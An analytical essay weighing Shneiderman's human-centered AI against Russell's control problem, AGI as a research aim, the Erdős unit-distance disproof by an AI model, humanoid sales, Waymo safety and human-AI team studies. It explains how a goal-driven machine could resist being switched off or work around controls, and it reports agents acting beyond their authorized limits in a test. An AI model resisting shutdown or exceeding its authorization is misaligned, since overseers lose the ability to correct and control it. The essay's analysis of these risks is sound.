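Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, agrees with Shneiderman about humanoid robots. In a podcast excerpt transcribed in *Stuart Russell on Humanoid Robots* (Nick R.J., 2025), Russell calls a robot's human likeness "a lie". He thinks it gives people false expectations about how the robot will behave and what moral rights it has, and could make them reluctant to switch it off.

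Russell is mainly concerned with what machines will be able to do, whatever they look like. Carnegie Council (2020) interviewed him after a lecture titled "How Not to Destroy the World with AI", about his book *Human Compatible: AI and the Problem of Control*. He expects machines to become more capable than people. In a passage from the 2019 book quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible*, he put his own timeline at about eighty years but warned that superintelligent AI could arrive suddenly if it needed only one more conceptual breakthrough. He does not want to give up on such AI, and in another passage, reproduced in Lovelace's *Human compatible book review*, he promises "almost unimaginable benefits" if people can keep control.

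Russell's problem can arise without anyone choosing it, although Shneiderman writes as though designers could simply decline to build autonomy. For example, people might give a very capable machine a fixed goal and keep an off switch. If they switch the machine off, it won't reach the goal, so a plan that prevents them from doing so will score better than one that doesn't, even though nobody programmed the machine to resist. A control panel helps only if the person can judge the machine's plan and the machine doesn't work around the panel, and neither is safe to assume once the machine is the better planner.

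Russell proposes to make machines uncertain about what people want, as the host of an Aventine interview with him explains. To see why this might help, suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60 percent chance of gaining its user 10 points and a 40 percent chance of losing the user 10. If it goes ahead, the expected gain is 2 points. If it first lets the user veto the plan, and the user knows which case is true, the user will block the plan when it is bad, and the expected gain rises to 6. A machine that was already certain of the plan would gain nothing by asking. The advantage also shrinks if the user often judges badly, which is one reason to regard the problem as unsolved.

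Shneiderman and Russell both start from the difficulty of working out what people want. In his 1997 position statement, Shneiderman doubted that computers could easily determine users' intentions, and concluded that users should specify what they want by choosing visible actions. Russell would have the machine keep learning what people want and defer to them while it is unsure. Shneiderman's approach is simpler and works well when the user understands the choices. He has no comparable answer for a machine that understands the choices better than the user does, because he denies that machines can exceed human intelligence in any meaningful sense. If he is wrong about that, good interface design will not be enough. He could still reply that if we don't know how to control such a machine, we have a very good reason not to build it.

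### AGI as an aim for a whole field

Even people who want very capable machines may doubt that AGI is a useful name for the aim. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to it as a "north-star goal", a single aim that guides the whole field. They argue that the term suggests a consensus that doesn't exist. OpenAI's charter describes AGI in terms of valuable work, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports that the company's agreement with Microsoft defined it as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. When the aim is this vague, researchers can interpret almost any result as progress towards it. The vagueness also hides decisions about which abilities matter, and the cost of computing leaves those decisions largely to a few companies. They recommend pursuing many specific goals and giving other disciplines and the people affected by the technology a say in choosing them.

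Shneiderman could welcome much of this argument, but unlike his, it doesn't depend on machines being unable to match people or on autonomy being dangerous. Someone could accept all of it and still build a fully autonomous robot, provided the project had a specific purpose and didn't crowd out everyone else's. The argument is also a reason not to make human-centered AI the field's only aim, although Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do offer "the support and benefit of human beings" to anyone who wants an overarching goal.

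The best reply is to define AGI more carefully. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI, similar to the levels for self-driving cars. They grade a system by how well it performs compared with skilled adults, and on how wide a range of tasks. Researchers can then measure and debate progress, and link particular risks to particular levels. Morris and her colleagues rate autonomy separately because people may choose to use a very capable system only as a tool. Shneiderman should approve of this separation, since he criticizes the car industry's levels as the product of a one-dimensional scale.

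Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may deal with some of their complaints, including the false consensus. They answer that the term "AGI" will feed hype however carefully researchers define it, and that people value AGI as a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They are probably right about the hype. The conflict is less clear, because a broad aim can leave room for narrower ones. The Dartmouth proposal listed language, neural networks and abstraction as separate problems, and Gonçalves argues that its loose definition of AI, taken from Turing, held the field together while its techniques changed. But much of the dispute is about how to divide money and computers among those problems, which no definition settles.

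### Performance without understanding

The Dartmouth researchers expected to describe intelligence and then simulate it. Developers of modern language models mostly skip the description. They train a neural network on enormous amounts of text, and it learns to use language without anyone first explaining how people use it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further and write that AI research "is no longer concerned with modeling human cognition". Turing partly foresaw this when he wrote that a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

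This is awkward for Shneiderman's distinction because his science goal combines understanding people with matching their performance. That combination made sense while people thought that matching human performance required understanding people. Gonçalves argues that researchers have still learned something from machines that pass Turing's test. Models improve in characteristic ways once their data and computing power pass certain thresholds, and a machine can master language from patterns of use, without handwritten rules. These are scientific findings, and the second counts against theories that language requires such rules. But they concern what a learner can do, which may differ from how people learn, since a child learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model does. Shneiderman's 2022 definition is broad enough to include such findings, though researchers can now make them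 after building a machine that performs well.

A company that trains a general model to outperform people and sells access to it doesn't fit neatly under either of Shneiderman's goals. It pursues human-level performance because it expects customers to pay for it, not because it wants to explain the human mind or has mistaken a laboratory project for a product. To object to such a company, Shneiderman has to argue that it is wrong about what people want, or that getting it would make them worse off.

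## What the evidence shows where the two sides disagree

More than a billion people now use general-purpose language models, so the companies that sell them were right that people would want them. Shneiderman's objections therefore have to be about what those people gain or lose, or about what researchers could have built instead.

### General ability and useful tools

In his essay on AI and alchemy, quoted in Maryland Today, Shneiderman wrote that the real progress was in "systems that enhance—rather than replace—human capabilities". If he is right, the most useful products should come from people who set out to build tools, and pursuing human-level ability should mostly divert effort from that work. Supporters of AGI expected general ability to become useful in ways nobody had planned.

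Language models fit the second prediction better. Shneiderman himself credits the science goal with speech recognition and translation, which each do one job, but a single language model does many, including work for people its developers never studied.

Product design mattered too. OpenAI had offered its GPT-3 model to programmers since 2020, but the general public began using its models widely only in late 2022, after the company had trained a later model to follow instructions and put it behind a chat window. This fits Shneiderman's mildest claim, that turning a laboratory result into a good product takes a different kind of work. The number of users doesn't show whether the same money would have done more good elsewhere. But the research produced one of the most widely used tools in the world, so it is hard to keep describing it as a distraction from useful tools.

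Shneiderman also claimed in 2020 that the human is "always the creative force". A mathematical result from May 2026 is a good test of that claim. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by choosing a distance that occurs in many directions on the grid and shrinking the grid until that distance was one unit. For example, the distance 5 separates points five steps apart along a row, and also points three steps across and four up from each other. His count was n to the power 1 + c/log log n, where c is a fixed number. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

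An internal OpenAI model proved Erdős wrong. His grid points can stand for numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with richer number systems in which many more numbers have size exactly 1, and each of those numbers is a step between two points one unit apart. No single system beats the grid by enough, so the model used an endless sequence of increasingly complicated ones. With n points, it obtained at least n to the power 1 + δ pairs that are one unit apart, where δ is a fixed number above zero. In the simplified proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper, soon raised δ to about 0.014.

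People contributed less to this proof than Shneiderman's claim requires. OpenAI (2026) said the model was general-purpose and had not been trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", and people then worked on the exposition with another AI tool. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, called this the first famous open problem that AI had solved with no human intervention after training, apart from someone giving it the problem.

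The AI critic Gary Marcus disputes that description and calls the proof AI-assisted rather than AI-generated, as Gasarch (2026) notes in *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI*. Gasarch sides with the mathematicians, though he suspects there is a continuum between AI-assisted and AI-generated proofs. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, so we can't infer from this one success how often it fails. Still, the success doesn't look like a fluke. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a paper about a system that organizes many AI agents into a research effort, describes a run on the same problem with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and no internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the agents had a 22-page draft with the same central construction.

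A better defense of Shneiderman is that the model combined known ideas. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that it "did not invent something fundamentally new", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. But Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, says that to find the same proof, a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to generalize his grid to other number systems, and know the right parts of a distant field. The model did all of this, and people would certainly call a mathematician creative for doing it.

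Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Even so, he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians could not explain away as easier than expected, and events since then have favored that bet.

People still chose the problem, checked the answer and found a simpler version of the argument, but "always" was too strong. In a comment on Gasarch's post, Bubeck defends listing OpenAI as the paper's only author because so much work goes into creating such a model. Perhaps the claim could also be saved this way, by counting the people who built the model as the creative ones. But by that reasoning, a teacher would be the creative force behind everything her students discover.

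### Human-like robots and human-like conversation

Shneiderman saw little commercial future for human-like robots, and the failures he cited up to 2020, such as Pepper, supported his view. Makers of humanoids are betting that a machine shaped like a person can work in buildings and with tools made for people.

Sales have grown sharply since then. TechNode (2026) reported in January that the research firm Omdia expected shipments of about 13,000 humanoids worldwide for 2025. In August TechNode reported about 19,100 shipments for the first half of 2026, up from about 5,100 a year earlier. Manufacturers therefore shipped more humanoids in six months than SoftBank had sold Peppers by 2020. Counterpoint Research's count is higher. It credits the Chinese maker AgiBot with about 9,700 robots, or 43 percent of the market, which implies a total of roughly 22,500.

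How buyers use the robots is less clear. TechNode's report puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 percent of shipments, up from about 50 percent a year earlier. In Counterpoint Research's breakdown, more than 60 percent went to two other categories, entertainment and performance, and data production and research. The two firms may sort robots differently, since a robot that dances at a trade fair is in commercial use even though it does no factory work.

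Counterpoint's categories are more useful for judging Shneiderman's prediction. He accepts that human-like robots can entertain, so sales for entertainment don't count against it. A robot that a laboratory buys to collect training data serves the science goal, and its sale doesn't show that the human shape is useful to customers. The fairest test is service and guidance, the kind of work Pepper was built for. That category accounted for about 19 percent of shipments, or roughly 4,300 robots in six months if Counterpoint's two sets of figures are compatible. But Counterpoint describes shops such as unstaffed pharmacies as important places to gather training data, so some of these robots may also be partly research equipment.

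The evidence is against the idea that customers simply reject humanoids, but it doesn't yet show that they prefer a humanoid for useful work. Shipments count all robots that leave a factory, including any that are never used, and neither firm compares a humanoid with a wheeled machine doing the same job. TechNode reports a projection of 500,000 shipments by 2030. If that comes true, it will be much harder to attribute the demand to shows and laboratories.

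Chatbots need separate treatment because they resemble people in manner but not in form. ChatGPT's success is evidence that people don't dislike machines that converse like humans, but it doesn't prove that they want the human-like manner. They may tolerate or ignore it because the model is so capable. To find out, a company would have to offer people a choice between ChatGPT and an equally capable model that never says "I".

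The stronger evidence for Shneiderman is about harm. On October 14, 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports their allegation that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

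These are allegations, and complaints about individual cases don't show how common the harm is among so many users. Some of the alleged harms also don't depend on the machine seeming human, since bad medical advice is dangerous in a search result too. Encouraging a delusion is different, because users plausibly trust a machine more when it talks like a sympathetic friend.

If the allegations are true, they support Shneiderman's warning about human-like machines but undermine his commercial argument against them. He had pointed to failed products as a sign that people don't want such machines, but the lawsuits describe people who accepted one too readily. In that case, lack of demand won't stop companies from making them.

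### Control of cars and agents

Shneiderman wants designers to combine high automation with high human control, and in *Human-Centered AI* he argues against driverless cars and humanoids that would take over people's everyday duties. Supporters of autonomy think people are better off handing over some of those duties.

For driving, the crash data favor the supporters of autonomy. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of driverless Waymo taxis with those of human drivers in the same cities. Per mile, the taxis had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 92 percent fewer that injured a pedestrian. Their peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

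Kusano and his co-authors work for Waymo, which has an interest in the answer. Serious crashes are also rare enough to make the 85 percent figure uncertain. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so 56.7 million miles is too few to conclude much about deaths. But the differences are large and hard to reconcile with a general rule that a person should be driving.

Shneiderman could reply that comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers leaves out the car he would build first, which a person drives with the help of excellent collision avoidance. The human benchmark includes many old cars with no such help, so part of Waymo's advantage may come from sensors and automatic braking that a human-driven car could also have.

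His other reply is that people still have some control over a Waymo. The passenger chooses the destination and can ask the car to pull over, and company staff provide guidance when the software can't resolve a problem such as a closed road. This is a form of supervisory control, much like NASA's control of its rovers. But nobody in a control center can brake in time for a child who runs into the road, so most of the safety depends on the software.

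Aircraft landings provide a counterexample. In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Autor and Manyika (2025) compare automatic landing systems with the head-up display, a transparent screen that shows the pilot the plane's path against the view outside. The display automates less, because the pilot keeps flying, but airlines have found that tail strikes and burst tires are less common when pilots land with it than when the automatic system lands the plane. A trained pilot with a good display differs greatly from an average driver, and designers can learn little about one case from the other.

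AI agents are harder to supervise than either, because they may work for hours on tasks with no fixed procedure. They are also improving fast. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of them. Thirteen months later, Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

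That counts against the expectation that people would remain in control because machines could not do the work without them. In August 2025, Autor and Manyika predicted that AI probably would not be ready for full automation, in any meaningful sense, for most of the next decade. Their forecast now looks too cautious for much freelance work. Still, an agent that succeeds 41 percent of the time fails more often than not, so the customer needs someone who can recognize a bad result.

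The index measures whether an agent can finish a job, not whether a person could have stopped or redirected it along the way. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents had acted outside their authorized limits during a test. Nobody has yet shown that the kind of control panel Shneiderman recommends would keep such agents under control. His worry about autonomy looks better founded for agents than for cars, though the agents' growing success gives companies a strong reason to use them.

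### Performance and skill

Shneiderman's program also predicts that a person with a good AI tool will do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by pooling 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

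The average conceals a pattern. If people were better than the AI at a task, adding the AI improved on both. If the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own. Two tasks from a single set of experiments show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

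Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine. For example, people who could barely spot fake reviews also couldn't tell when the machine had correctly identified one. Across the experiments, showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. This is a difficulty for Shneiderman, who recommends explanations as a way to keep people in control.

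The AI systems in these experiments are now outdated, and most of the experiments tested one arrangement, in which the AI advises and the person decides. Only three divided the task between person and machine in advance, and their small average gain is too uncertain to be strong evidence. Results were also better when people created something, such as a text or an image, than when they chose among fixed options. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of work on human-AI collaboration, describes the same difference between creating and deciding.

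Newer evidence from medicine is more encouraging. Autor and Manyika cite a 2025 study of 2,133 written medical cases, which pooled diagnoses that doctors and AI models had made separately. The pooled diagnoses were right on 15 to 20 percent more cases than an AI alone. Autor and Manyika describe the doctors as reviewing the AI's suggestions, although the doctors worked separately from the AI. The result is good evidence that doctors and AI make different mistakes, but weak evidence that a doctor with the final say will catch the AI's mistakes. In a 2024 experiment that Autor and Manyika also discuss, radiologists had the final say over a tool that outperformed two-thirds of them, and on average their diagnoses did not improve.

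The evidence on performance leans against a general rule that a person should make the final decision. As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews. There may be other reasons to keep a person in charge, such as legal responsibility, but a company can't assume that the person will also improve the results.

Another problem is that a person can perform better with a tool but become less able without it. In *On Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a review of Shneiderman's book, the philosopher Gloria Andrada argues that people who can do more with a computer have sometimes outsourced an ability instead of amplifying it. Her example is satellite navigation, which gets drivers to their destination but can weaken their sense of direction. Shneiderman, however, includes a navigation app among his examples of good design.

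The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest offers a way to sort such cases in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2026). She defines AI very broadly, as a relationship in which a device appears to do some of a person's mental work, and divides its effects into three types. Enhancement is beneficial and teaches people new skills. Replacement is neutral and leaves their skills as they were. Displacement is harmful because people lose a skill or never acquire it.

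The type depends on the user as well as the device. In Guest's account, a child who uses a calculator before learning to add is a case of displacement, while an adult who can already add loses nothing. The boundaries are not always clear. Guest describes the adult's calculator as a likely enhancement in the text of the 2025 preprint but lists it as replacement in the table.

A child using a calculator is a problem for Shneiderman's two axes, automation and human control. Automation is high because the machine does all the arithmetic. Control is also high because the child decides what to enter, sees the answer at once and can clear it with one key. Shneiderman usually wants a design to be high on both, but the child still doesn't learn to add. A designer would have to test what people can do after the tool has been taken away to detect that.
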